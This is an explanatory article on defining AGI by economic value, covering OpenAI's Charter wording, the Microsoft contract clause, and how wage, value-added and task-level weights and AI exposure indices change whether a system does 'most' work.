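# Weighting AI capabilities by economic value in definitions of AGI

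## What do economic definitions of AGI say?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can handle the wide range of problems people handle, rather than one narrow class of them such as chess or translation. Researchers have never agreed on what would count as reaching it. Cognitive definitions require a system to reason, remember and learn as well as a person does, while economic definitions require it to do the work people get paid for. The second kind can lead to economic weighting, which means counting each domain of ability in proportion to the money paid for work that uses it. Mastering bookkeeping would then bring a system closer to AGI than mastering poetry would, because far more money goes to bookkeepers than to poets.

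The best-known economic definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition appears in passing in a statement of the company's mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, and the Charter doesn't expand on it. But the Charter also makes a commitment that depends on what counts as AGI. OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. It said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Someone might therefore have to decide whether a real system is about to meet the definition.

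### The Charter's eleven words

"Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that needs a person to direct each step. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* treats autonomy as one half of the definition and breadth across kinds of work as the other. But autonomy comes in degrees, and the Charter sets no threshold. If a system drafts a contract and a lawyer corrects it line by line, it is unclear whether the system has done the work or only helped with it.

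The plural "systems" could include a group of specialised programs, each better than people at its own job but none of them general in any ordinary sense. OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft, its largest early backer, apparently used the more demanding singular, "a highly autonomous system", according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, a copy of a news item from The Verge about exhibits in the Musk v. Altman trial.

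"Outperform" is a stricter requirement than the wording of some similar definitions. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) presents it alongside Google's definition, which requires AGI only to be "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", and Microsoft's description of AGI as the point where AI matches people at all tasks. OpenAI did not specify whether a system must outperform humans on quality, speed or cost, so it is unclear whether a system outperforms a professional translator if its translations are slightly worse but cost a thousandth as much. OpenAI also did not specify whether the comparison is with a random adult, a typical professional or the best person in the field, which are very different standards.

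"Most" presumably means more than half, but that could be half of all tasks, jobs, hours or dollars, and the same system could qualify as AGI by one of these measures and not by another. "Most economically valuable work" could also mean only the best-paid work, though the grammar makes this reading a stretch.

"Economically valuable work" includes physical work, so lorry driving and nursing count along with programming. It may or may not include raising one's own children, which is valuable but unpaid. The phrase also doesn't specify which year's work counts. The work that people did for pay in 2018 differs from the work they will do once machines have taken over part of it, so a system could meet the definition for the 2018 work but not for the later work.

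The Charter gives no list of tasks, no weights and no human comparison group, so anyone applying its definition has to supply all three.

### Tasks, occupations and the money attached to them

Economists who try to fill these gaps usually begin with occupations, such as paralegal, and the tasks within them, such as searching case law. For the United States, the standard source is O*NET, the government's database of occupations and the tasks, skills and activities in each. O*NET contains no prices, and employers pay for whole jobs rather than individual tasks, so researchers need a rule for dividing a job's pay among its tasks. They disagree about which rule to use.

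The wage bill and value added are two monetary measures that come up often. The wage bill is total pay in an occupation or a whole economy, which equals the number of workers times their average pay. An occupation's wage share is its fraction of the economy's wage bill. Value added is the value of a sector's output minus the cost of the inputs it buys from others. It includes profits as well as wages, and its sum over all sectors is gross domestic product (GDP).

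The choice of weighting can make a large difference. Suppose a clinic employs 100 clerks at $40,000 a year and 10 surgeons at $400,000, so each group has a wage bill of $4 million, and an AI system outperforms the clerks at every task but the surgeons at none.

| What one counts | The system's share |
|---|---|
| Workers | 91% |
| Occupations | 50% |
| Wage bill | 50% |
| Value added | 40% |

The last row assumes that the clinic charges its patients $12 million and buys $2 million of supplies. Its value added is $10 million, of which $8 million goes to wages and $2 million stays with the owners, so the clerks' pay is 40% of value added. The same system does "most" of the clinic's work when work is measured by the number of workers, but not when it is measured in money.

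### Relatives of the Charter's definition

The idea of using employment to measure machine intelligence is older than OpenAI. In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* to replace Alan Turing's imitation game, which a machine passes by conversing like a person. Nilsson suggested measuring progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines could perform acceptably. This is a lower bar than outperforming humans, as OpenAI's definition requires, and it counts jobs rather than their dollar value.

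Surveys of AI researchers use two related milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions include cost in the comparison, whereas OpenAI's leaves open whether cost counts. They also replace OpenAI's "most" with "every" or "any", which makes weights unnecessary because machines must be able to do low-value work too.

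*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites forecasts from a 2023 survey for two economic milestones. The median date for high-level machine intelligence, which is defined by tasks, was 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. Full automation of labor, which is defined by occupations, was given an even chance only by 2116. The survey is too old for these dates to be of much use as forecasts, but the 69-year gap between them is odd. Occupations are made of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be close together. The most likely explanation is that people picture something different when they hear "task" than when they hear "occupation", so a definition of AGI that doesn't specify the unit of work may mean different things to different readers.

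Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, explicitly weights jobs by money in his definition. As Fletcher and Khan describe it, an AI agent passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if it performs the job and an employer ends up hiring it without knowing that it is an AI. The quality of the work is therefore judged by an employer with money at stake. Mann would say that "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI, is here once AI can pass for 50% of "money-weighted" jobs.

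### The profit test and the end of the contract clause

The economic definition was also used as a legal term. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) collected the public statements about it in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. From 2019, OpenAI licensed its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, and the arrival of AGI would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to later technology. Willison remarks that the two companies therefore needed a more concrete definition than the Charter's.

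The companies reportedly chose a sum of money. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported on their 2023 agreement, which neither had published. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, the agreement combined a version of the Charter's wording with a second condition that the systems be able to generate the maximum returns due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion.

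That figure measures what OpenAI owed its investors and has no evident connection to what a system can do. Profit also depends on prices and competition. If three companies built equally capable systems and undercut each other, perhaps none would ever earn $100 billion, and by this test none of the systems would be AGI. Fletcher and Khan add that it is unclear, even in accounting terms, what it means for an AI to "generate" a profit, and that such a threshold may give the parties a reason to delay declaring AGI or to keep capabilities vague.

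The clause did not last. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, and that it would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel had done so. A joint statement that Microsoft published in February 2026 left the contractual definition and the verification process unchanged. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which the payments run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the clause was gone, and The Decoder also reported that it was.

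At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a reporter asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whether the company was formally declaring AGI. Brockman answered that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He also said that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Axios, 2026). Business Standard found no formal claim of AGI in the launch materials.

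OpenAI's other statements about AGI have become looser too. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, according to The Decoder. Altman's *Our principles* (2026), dated the day before the amended Microsoft deal, repeated the mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity but did not define the term. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interpreted the document as shifting emphasis from AGI to the effects AI already has. Altman still uses the term, however, and expects OpenAI to have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*, which relays an interview with TIME. OpenAI has not withdrawn the Charter's definition, nor has it shown how any system meets it.

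### A definition that leaves money out

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) contrasts most sharply with economic definitions. It defines AGI as a system that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. To make this measurable, the paper uses ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists developed from a century of test results. The ten are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

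Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 (2023) a score of 27% and GPT-5 (2025) a score of 57%. GPT-5 earned the full 10% each for mathematics and for reading and writing, but 0% for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. Wage statistics have no category for memory storage, so an economic definition would reflect this deficit only through the jobs that the system failed to do as a result.

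Weighting every domain equally is still a choice of weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues made to favour breadth. They concede that other schemes could be reasonable and that a single total can hide a crippling gap. Their weights affect only partial scores, however, because AGI requires 100%, and a system can reach that only with full marks in every domain, whatever positive weights are used. The Charter sets its threshold at "most", so the weights determine whether a system qualifies, and OpenAI didn't specify any.

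Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out economic know-how. They define "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and do not offer their score as a predictor of automation. They also leave out physical skills. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

### Why count money at all?

The best argument for an economic definition is that it addresses what most people outside the field want to know. Households live on wages, and governments tax those wages. A system that could do half of all paid work, despite uneven abilities, would matter more to both than one that had perfect scores on memory and reasoning tests but replaced no workers.

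Its defenders also claim that it can be checked. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, an opinion newsletter, argues that one could test the Charter's definition because "it pointed at payroll", whereas nobody can test a personal judgement at a press briefing. This is right as far as it goes, but payrolls record whom employers pay, which is not the same as what machines can do. Employers may be slow to adopt a capable system, or the law may require a human signature, and payrolls may shrink in a recession that has nothing to do with AI. The check would also tend to come late, after the jobs had gone. Aguilera Briones ran into a version of this problem when he took the claim that current systems are already AGI, because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and put it to several families of definition. The economic family returned no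 verdict, for want of evidence that AI was actually substituting for labour. (He chose and scored the definitions himself, and says that others would need to repeat the exercise.)

The main objection is that economic value is not a cognitive property. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the iPhone, which generates billions in economic value without being generally intelligent. This example is decisive against the profit test but rather weak against the Charter, since an iPhone does not outperform humans at most work. The clinic provides a better case against the Charter. The AI system there covered exactly half of the wage bill, just short of "most". Suppose the surgeons' pay falls from $400,000 to $300,000, perhaps because more of them have moved to town. Their wage bill drops to $3 million, and the clerks' $4 million becomes 57% of the total. The system now outperforms humans at most of the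 clinic's work as measured by pay, even though its abilities have not changed. A defender of the Charter can accept this and reply that the definition was only ever about a system's place in the economy, but then "intelligence" is a misleading name for what it measures.

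## How are economic weights calculated, and how much do the choices matter?

Economic weighting comes down to a weighted average. Someone divides work into domains, gives each domain a weight, measures how well an AI system performs in each, and adds up the products:

*score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)*

Each *w* is the weight of one domain, and the weights sum to one. Each *p* is the system's performance in that domain. In the simplest version, *p* is 1 if the system outperforms people and 0 if it doesn't, so the score is the weighted share of work that the system does better than people. On the most natural reading of OpenAI's Charter, a system is AGI once that score passes 0.5.

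A plain average still gives every item the same weight, so whoever draws up the list implicitly chooses the weights. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which topics like mathematics and coding took up 39.7% of AI benchmarking effort, while the related occupations make up 3.5% of American jobs. A plain average over those benchmarks would weight these topics about eleven times as heavily as their share of jobs would.

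### One economy under different weights

Suppose an economy has a hundred workers in four domains, and an AI system outperforms people in only two of them, office work and software.

| Domain | Workers | Average pay | Wage bill | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual and care work | 60 | $30,000 | $1.80m | $3.6m |
| Office work | 30 | $60,000 | $1.80m | $2.2m |
| Software | 9 | $130,000 | $1.17m | $1.5m |
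| Research | 1 | $150,000 | $0.15m | $0.2m |
| **Share the AI covers** | **39%** | | **60%** | **49%** |

The system also covers two of the four domains. It therefore does "most" of the work by wages, but falls just short of half by value added, falls well short by headcount, and does exactly half by number of domains. A little over $100,000 more in software profits would be enough to push its value-added share past 50%.

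The result of counting domains depends on where one draws the boundaries. If a statistician splits office work into bookkeeping and customer service, a system that can do both covers three domains out of five instead of two out of four. Counts of occupations have this problem on a larger scale. Wan and colleagues estimate that current language models could save workers at least a quarter of their time on half or more of the tasks in 47% of US occupations. That figure counts each occupation once, however many people work in it, so these occupations could account for a very different share of workers or pay.

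Weighting by headcount counts a carer and a software developer equally, while weighting by wage bill counts the developer more than four times as heavily, on the theory that pay reflects what someone's work contributes. Value added also includes profits, so it gives more weight to domains where owners earn a lot from buildings and machines. In the invented economy, half the value added in manual and care work goes to owners, which is why the AI's share falls from 60% to 49%.

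The gap between wages and value added can be much wider in real data. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, lists both for the United States. Real estate and leasing accounts for 13.8% of GDP, and professional, scientific and technical services for 8.1%. But the five mainly digital occupations it covers in real estate earn about $62 billion a year in total, against about $741 billion for the five in professional services. Much of the real estate sector's output is rent on buildings, which is not earned by doing tasks.

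Researchers nevertheless sometimes use wages as a stand-in for GDP. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a test of AI agents on long computer tasks, uses the wage bill as a "GDP proxy" to describe which parts of the economy its tasks represent. Document preparation has the largest share at 23.8%, followed by software and databases at 17.8%. These shares are a reasonable guide to where office wages go, but they don't reflect GDP well in a sector like real estate.

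One could also weight a task by its market price, meaning what a customer pays for the finished work, such as a translated contract. An advantage is that this values the result rather than the hours worked. The price has to be multiplied by the quantity sold, because a $10,000 job that comes up once a year matters less to the economy than a $10 job that comes up a million times. Most tasks have no market price, because employees do them inside firms and nobody sells them separately. For those tasks, researchers usually multiply the time a task takes by the worker's hourly wage instead.

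### Dividing a job's pay among its tasks

AI systems are rarely equally good at everything in a job, so weights must be assigned to individual tasks, of which O*NET lists 18,796. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) calculates a weighted average within each occupation by multiplying each task's score by the estimated share of working time it takes and adding up the results. The same shares can be used to divide the occupation's pay among its tasks. Other researchers weight tasks by importance or frequency instead of time, or by a mixture of these.

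Suppose every office worker in the invented economy handles correspondence and checks contracts. Correspondence comes up hourly and takes 80% of the working day. Contracts come up once or twice a week, but workers rate checking them 5 out of 5 for importance and correspondence only 3. Suppose also that a weaker AI system outperforms people at software and correspondence but not at checking contracts.

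| Rule for splitting the $60,000 salary | Pay assigned to correspondence | AI's share of the whole wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | $48,000 | 53% |
| Average of frequency, importance and relevance | $30,200 | 42% |
| Importance | $22,500 | 38% |
| Two to the power of importance | $12,000 | 31% |

The choice of splitting rule alone decides whether this system does "most" of the work, even after everyone has agreed to weight by wages.

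Researchers have used all of these rules. Patwardhan and colleagues average O*NET's ratings of frequency, importance and relevance (the share of workers who say that a task belongs to their job, which the example sets at 100% for both tasks). They use the result to decide which occupations are mainly digital, not to divide pay, and they fill in any missing rating with the average for the occupation's other tasks. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of how much work people could hand to AI agents, multiplies importance by frequency. *Working with AI* (2025) multiplies relevance by two to the power of importance, so each extra point on the five-point importance scale doubles a task's weight. The justification is that the scale covers an extremely broad range, which a linear reading would compress. This is plausible, but the base of two is a judgement, and three would have been about as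 easy to defend.

Time seems the most objective of these, but O*NET doesn't record it. In its surveys, workers report how often they do a task, on a seven-step scale that runs up to "hourly or more", but not how long the task takes each time. Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016), in *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box*, converted these frequencies into shares of a job. They noted that the answers are very consistent within one job but can seem to contradict each other across jobs. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) adds an estimate of how long each instance of a task takes. Multiplying those estimates by O*NET's frequencies at first produced more hours than people work in a week, according to the government's household survey, so the method forces the task times to fit within the working week.

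Other studies use cruder substitutes. Mouchel and colleagues report that the best-known index of AI exposure, from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, weights tasks by whether O*NET labels them core or supplemental, and that two Anthropic researchers asked the company's model Claude to estimate task times. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), a study of the UK civil service, uses the order of duties in job adverts. It assumes that duties near the top take up more of the role, and gives each duty 75% of the weight of the one above. The first of ten duties then gets about 26% of the total weight and the last about 2%. The study also tries other rates of decline, including none, which would give each of the ten duties 10%.

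Even with better data on hours, splitting a salary by time assumes that every hour of work is worth the same. An hour of a surgeon's paperwork counts as much as an hour of surgery, though it is probably worth less, since the hospital could hire a clerk to do it for a fraction of the surgeon's pay. A time-based weight would then overstate the value of an AI system that does only the paperwork. Importance ratings avoid this mistake, but converting them into dollars requires an arbitrary formula like the ones above.

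The performance half of the formula involves similar choices. Many studies measure task exposure, a judgement that AI could do a task or greatly speed it up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Some tasks are exposed only if someone first builds extra software around the AI, and researchers commonly give those tasks half credit. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated Eloundou and colleagues' index with different amounts of credit. The number of US workers in occupations that score above 0.5 rose from 5.5 million with no credit to 74.1 million with full credit. They think data can't settle which amount to use, because the choice is about how much unrealised potential should count today.

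Cut-offs can have an even larger effect. *Working with AI* uses records of people's conversations with an AI chatbot to estimate the share of workers who have half of their tasks, weighted by importance, represented in those conversations. That share is roughly 0% if a task must account for 1% of the conversations to count, and roughly 100% if 0.01% is enough. The paper therefore compares occupations with one another and avoids claims about what fraction of the workforce AI affects. A definition of AGI based on "most" work needs an absolute fraction.

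### Counting wages twice

Researchers who put a dollar value on each task can easily count pay twice. Suppose an analyst prices an hour of software work at the developer's wage and an hour of care at the carer's. To get totals for the economy, the analyst should multiply these prices by hours worked, or roughly by headcount, which gives the wage bill. If the analyst multiplies by the wage bill instead, both the price and the weight include pay. In the invented economy, this would raise software from 24% of the total to 45%, though it employs only nine people in a hundred. The AI system that covers office work and software would rise from 60% to 77%.

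Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, set out to avoid this. They ask how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, using 220 tasks from GDPval, five from each of 44 occupations. For each task, an AI judge compares the system's work with a human expert's. If the system wins or ties, it earns the task's full value:

*task value = hours the expert took × median hourly wage in the occupation*

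If it loses, it earns nothing, but the cost of running it still counts against it. Because wages already enter here, Zeinali and colleagues leave them out of the weights:

*occupation's weight = sector's share of GDP × occupation's share of the sector's workers*

The nine sectors' GDP shares are rescaled to sum to one, and the second term counts only workers in the occupations tested. Finally, they average value, cost and energy with these weights, and divide:

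*net value per joule = (average value earned − average running cost) ÷ average energy used*

They also calculate the expert time saved per joule, which uses no task-level wages and so gives a simple check on how much the wage data matter. When they replaced median wages with mean wages, which very high earners pull upwards, the net value of GLM 5.2, a model from Z.ai, rose 16%, from $168 to $195 per megajoule (a million joules). Time saved per joule did not change.

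The weights keep wage differences within a sector from counting twice, but differences between sectors still can. Value added includes wages, so higher pay tends to raise a sector's share of GDP as well as the hourly value of its tasks. Applying this method to the invented economy, with each domain treated as a sector, gives software 42% of the total value, nearly as much as the 45% it got from outright double counting. Headcount would be the better weight for totaling the value of the economy's work. Zeinali and colleagues describe a more modest aim, an average over a GDP-weighted "benchmark portfolio", and their choice is defensible for that purpose.

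GDP shares are also a problem when a few occupations represent a whole sector. Five media occupations, such as editors and journalists, receive the entire weight of the information sector, which also includes telecoms and software publishing. As a result, arts and media work gets 7.1% of the total weight with 380,000 workers, while healthcare practitioners get 6.1% with 3.9 million. Real estate gets about 18%, all of it assigned to property managers, agents, brokers, rental clerks and concierges, so an AI system that became good at renting out flats would be credited with a large share of the flats' value.

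Even with the weights fixed, the leading group of occupations depends on the measure. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the human experts most often in personal care and service (here, concierges and recreation workers), on 96% of tasks. But a success in engineering was worth about five times as much, so architecture and engineering led in net value per task, at $205 compared with $54 for personal care and service. Computer and mathematical work led in net value per joule because it used less energy than engineering. Architecture and engineering led in time saved per joule, and protective service, including private detectives and police supervisors, had the most successes per joule.

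Some of this reshuffling is noise. The computer and mathematical group consists of only five tasks, all for software developers. When Zeinali and colleagues randomly removed one task from every group and repeated the calculation 10,000 times, computer work kept its lead in net value per joule 77% of the time, but engineering kept its lead in time saved per joule only 40% of the time. The AI judge is another source of error, since it agreed with human experts on 23 of the 32 comparisons they checked. These results are too uncertain to show which occupation group is ahead. The difference between engineering and concierge work in net value per task is easier to trust, because it comes mostly from longer tasks and higher wages.

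### Which country's work, and which year's?

The Charter doesn't specify which economy it refers to. Nearly all the weights so far come from American data, but the mix of work varies by country. Farming accounts for more than 40% of employment in India but less than 2% in the United States. Suppose an AI system outperforms people at 60% of non-farm work in both countries but at no farm work. Weighted by employment, it would outperform people at about 59% of American work but less than 36% of Indian work, so it would meet the Charter's threshold of "most" work only in the United States. However, farming produces less than a fifth of India's GDP, so weighted by value added, the system's share of Indian work would be close to half.

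A world average also requires choosing how to weight countries. *The Delegation Divide* weights 146 countries by number of workers, so India's farmers count in proportion to their numbers. Weighting by wage bill at market exchange rates would make rich countries dominate the average, and an hour of nursing in Ohio would count for many times as much as an hour of the same nursing in Bihar. This seems hard to justify if the aim is to measure what an AI system can do.

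Data for such comparisons are also limited. *The Delegation Divide* relies on international employment statistics that don't give any country's employment at the most detailed occupational level, so its index takes the detailed mix of jobs from a country in the same income group. Its task lists come from O*NET, which describes American jobs, so the index in effect assigns a Kenyan clerk the duties of an American clerk. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) instead judges each task separately for each country, since the same task may be easier to automate in one place than in another. This changes the performance half of the formula. Its checks with employment weights use American employment counts and don't change those judgements.

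The reference year matters for the same reasons. In 1900, about 40% of American workers were in farming, a share similar to India's today, so the system in the example would have fallen far short of "most" American work under 1900 weights. Machines account for much of the change since then, and AI could shift the weights in the same way by making the work it does cheaper. Zeinali and colleagues recommend recalculating their results as GDP shares, wages and employment change. That is good advice for a benchmark, but in a definition of AGI it would mean that a system could gain or lose AGI status because the economy changed, as happened in the clinic when the surgeons' pay fell. Fixing the weights at, say, 2018 levels would prevent this, but AI would then be measured against an outdated economy.

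## How much of the wage bill is exposed to AI?

A weighted average of AI's abilities needs a performance score for every task, but nobody has tested an AI system on every task in O*NET. Exposure indices instead use judgements by people or AI models about which tasks AI could greatly speed up. The OECD and the IMF rely on such judgements to describe which workers AI may affect, and the economist Daron Acemoglu has used them to forecast productivity growth.

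### From a list of tasks to a share of pay

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, set the pattern for later indices. The team, mostly from OpenAI, took 19,265 tasks from an earlier version of O*NET and asked whether access to a language model would at least halve the time a worker needs for each, at equal quality. Equal quality means that whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that AI had helped. Each task goes into one of four classes:

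| Class | Judgement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | AI can't halve the time, or quality suffers | 0 |
| E1 | A language model alone can halve the time | 1 |
| E2 | It could with extra software built around the model | 0.5 |
| E3 | It could with the ability to handle images | 0.5 |

Eloundou and colleagues merged E3 into E2 for their analysis and call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". Researchers then average the scores within each occupation and take an average across occupations, weighted by headcount or pay.

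Suppose travel agents spend 40% of their time writing to customers (E1), 30% changing bookings in the agency's own system (E2) and 30% meeting people in person (E0). Their exposure is 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.55. If a town's only workers are 100 travel agents earning $60,000 each and 200 cleaners earning $30,000 each, and the cleaners' work isn't exposed, average exposure is 18% by headcount and 27.5% by pay. Researchers often report a third figure, the share of workers in occupations that score above 0.5, which is 33% here.

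Human raters judged that a language model alone could halve the time on 15% of tasks, a class called direct exposure (E1), and that extra software would raise the share to 47%. GPT-4, which also labelled the tasks, gave 14% and 56%. The raters and GPT-4 put similar shares of tasks in E1 but mostly chose different ones. The published figures imply that GPT-4 picked only about a third of the tasks that the raters had put there. Their E1 labels still matched on 81% of all tasks, largely because both left most tasks out of the class.

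The human raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and the method didn't involve timing anyone at work. Eloundou and colleagues also warn that their analysis would largely fail if jobs can't be broken into separate tasks.

### Why use falls short of potential

In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published a measure called observed exposure, which counts a task only if people already use Claude for it at work. The task must score at least 0.5 on Eloundou and colleagues' scale and appear often enough in Claude's traffic. A qualifying task gets full credit if people hand it over to Claude completely and half credit if they work through it with Claude. Massenkoff and McCrory average these scores within occupations, weighted by time spent, and then across occupations, weighted by employment.

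By their calculation, language models could in theory speed up 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure there was 33%. In a table that The Decoder reproduced, computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 74.5%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, were in occupations with no observed exposure.

Part of this gap comes from how the measure works. If programmers did all their tasks together with Claude and never handed one over to it completely, their occupation would score 50%. The data also leave out other companies' AI products, so a lawyer's use of a specialised legal tool doesn't count.

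The rest of the gap may exist because the model isn't good enough, the law requires a person, the task needs particular software, or someone has to check the result. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, and Massenkoff and McCrory think that rating is right, but they never saw Claude doing it. Low use is therefore weak evidence that AI can't help.

Use is also weak evidence that AI does a task well, since people may use Claude for a task that it speeds up by only a tenth. Massenkoff and McCrory report that 97% of the Claude use they observed was for tasks that Eloundou and colleagues considered feasible. This gives the older ratings some support, but more than half of all tasks were rated feasible, including the kinds of writing and coding that are obvious uses for a chatbot.

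### Scoring the tasks again with seven models

Mouchel and colleagues built an index meant to fall between AI's theoretical potential and its observed use. They had seven openly available AI models label all of O*NET's 18,796 tasks. The labels describe a 2026 system that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software with the worker's own login, but has no custom links to an employer's internal systems.

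In the main version, each model also receives up to five passages from news stories and research abstracts, along with survey data on the occupation's working conditions. It must break the task into two to five parts and choose the label that fits whatever takes most of the time. A nurse's task therefore doesn't count as exposed just because AI can write up the notes afterwards. For comparison, Mouchel and colleagues ran the models again without the passages, the survey data or the instruction to break tasks down.

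One index is a plain average of the seven scores. The other is a weighted average, with weights chosen to bring the combined score as close as possible to the usage observed in Anthropic's task-level data.

The calibration provides limited information because about 92% of the tasks had a usage score of zero, so the best fit favoured whichever model gave the lowest scores. That model, Qwen3, received 51% of the weight, and two others received none. The average usage score was 0.067, but even Qwen3's scores averaged 0.205, so no mixture of the seven models could match the actual level of use. Mouchel and colleagues gave less weight to zeros on tasks that the models rated as exposed, because a zero may only reflect slow adoption, but this only reduced the problem. The usage data also depends on the 2023 ratings, because a task rated E0 in Eloundou and colleagues' data cannot count as used.

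The calibrated index nevertheless makes some plausible corrections. Court reporters fall from 0.96 in the 2023 index to 0.21 and general pediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86. It also makes clear mistakes. It puts 24% of the tasks with recorded Claude use in E0, including preparing and delivering chemistry lectures. Some of these ratings may be defensible, because using AI for a task doesn't necessarily halve the time it takes.

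The new scores are better than the old ones at predicting which tasks people use Claude for. Given two tasks that the 2023 index rates as feasible, one with recorded use and one without, the old scores rank the used task higher 54% of the time, counting ties as half, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. The new versions do so 64% to 67% of the time. The extra passages and instructions didn't improve the ranking, since the versions without them did at least as well. But they lowered the scores a great deal. With plain averaging, they cut the number of US workers in occupations above 0.5 from 69 million to 39 million.

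No outside human experts have validated the labels. The seven models are also much smaller than the frontier systems whose abilities they judged, and Mouchel and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their labels too cautious.

### Credit for software that nobody has built

The main difference between the 2023 index and its successor is in tasks that AI could speed up only with further software or the ability to handle images. The older index placed 41% of tasks in these classes, while the seven models placed between 12% and 24% in them. Six of the seven rated more tasks as directly exposed than the older index did. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how much weight these classes are given.

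| Credit | Workers above 0.5, 2023 index | Plain average | Calibrated | Average exposure, 2023 index | Plain average | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5m | 13.9m | 8.6m | 15% | 23% | 17% |
| 0.25 | 10.5m | 23.9m | 16.8m | 25% | 27% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 36.2m | 39.0m | 30.1m | 35% | 31% | 26% |
| 0.75 | 61.5m | 46.0m | 38.0m | 45% | 35% | 30% |
| 1 | 74.1m | 48.7m | 45.0m | 56% | 39% | 34% |

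The calibrated index counts more exposed workers than the 2023 index with no credit, and fewer with half credit or more. The worker counts also vary more than the averages, because a small change in exposure can move a whole occupation across the threshold. In the invented town, giving no credit for the booking system would lower the travel agents' exposure from 0.55 to 0.40, and the share of workers above 0.5 would fall from 33% to zero.

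Data could show how long the missing software would take to build and how much time it would save. Mouchel and colleagues argue that data could not show how much credit to give that software, because that depends on what the index is for. A government planning ten years of retraining has good reason to give it a lot of credit, while someone asking what current systems can do has good reason to give it none. One could instead treat the credit as the probability that the software will exist by some date, which would make it an ordinary forecast, but the choice of date would also depend on what the index is for.

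For a definition of AGI, it matters what the missing software would do. Some tasks are in E2 because the AI system lacks access to an employer's records. A new hire also lacks that access until someone sets up an account, so it seems unfair to hold this against the AI. Other tasks are in E2 because they need long-running monitoring or very high reliability, and software that provided those might be supplying an ability that the AI system itself lacks. Using a single number for the whole class would therefore misrepresent at least one of these cases.

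### What share of pay is exposed?

None of the figures so far is a share of pay. But Mouchel and colleagues also divide workers into fifths by the median wage of their occupation, which makes a rough estimate possible. This table gives average exposure in each fifth, with half credit for tasks that need more than a language model alone:

| Fifth of workers | Median wages | 2023 index | Plain average | Calibrated |
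|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-paid | $24,000–30,000 | 18% | 13% | 9% |
| Second | $30,000–38,000 | 31% | 25% | 21% |
| Third | $38,000–49,000 | 33% | 26% | 22% |
| Fourth | $49,000–77,000 | 44% | 41% | 35% |
| Highest-paid | $77,000–202,000 | 50% | 49% | 42% |

This estimate takes the middle of each pay band as its average pay, except in the top band, where it uses $110,000 because a few very well-paid occupations stretch the range. On that basis, about 40% of the wage bill is exposed in the 2023 index, 37% in the plain average and 31% in the calibrated index. These shares are five or six percentage points higher than when weighted by headcount, because better-paid work is more exposed in all three. The estimate ignores pay differences within each band, and the wage data are from 2021.

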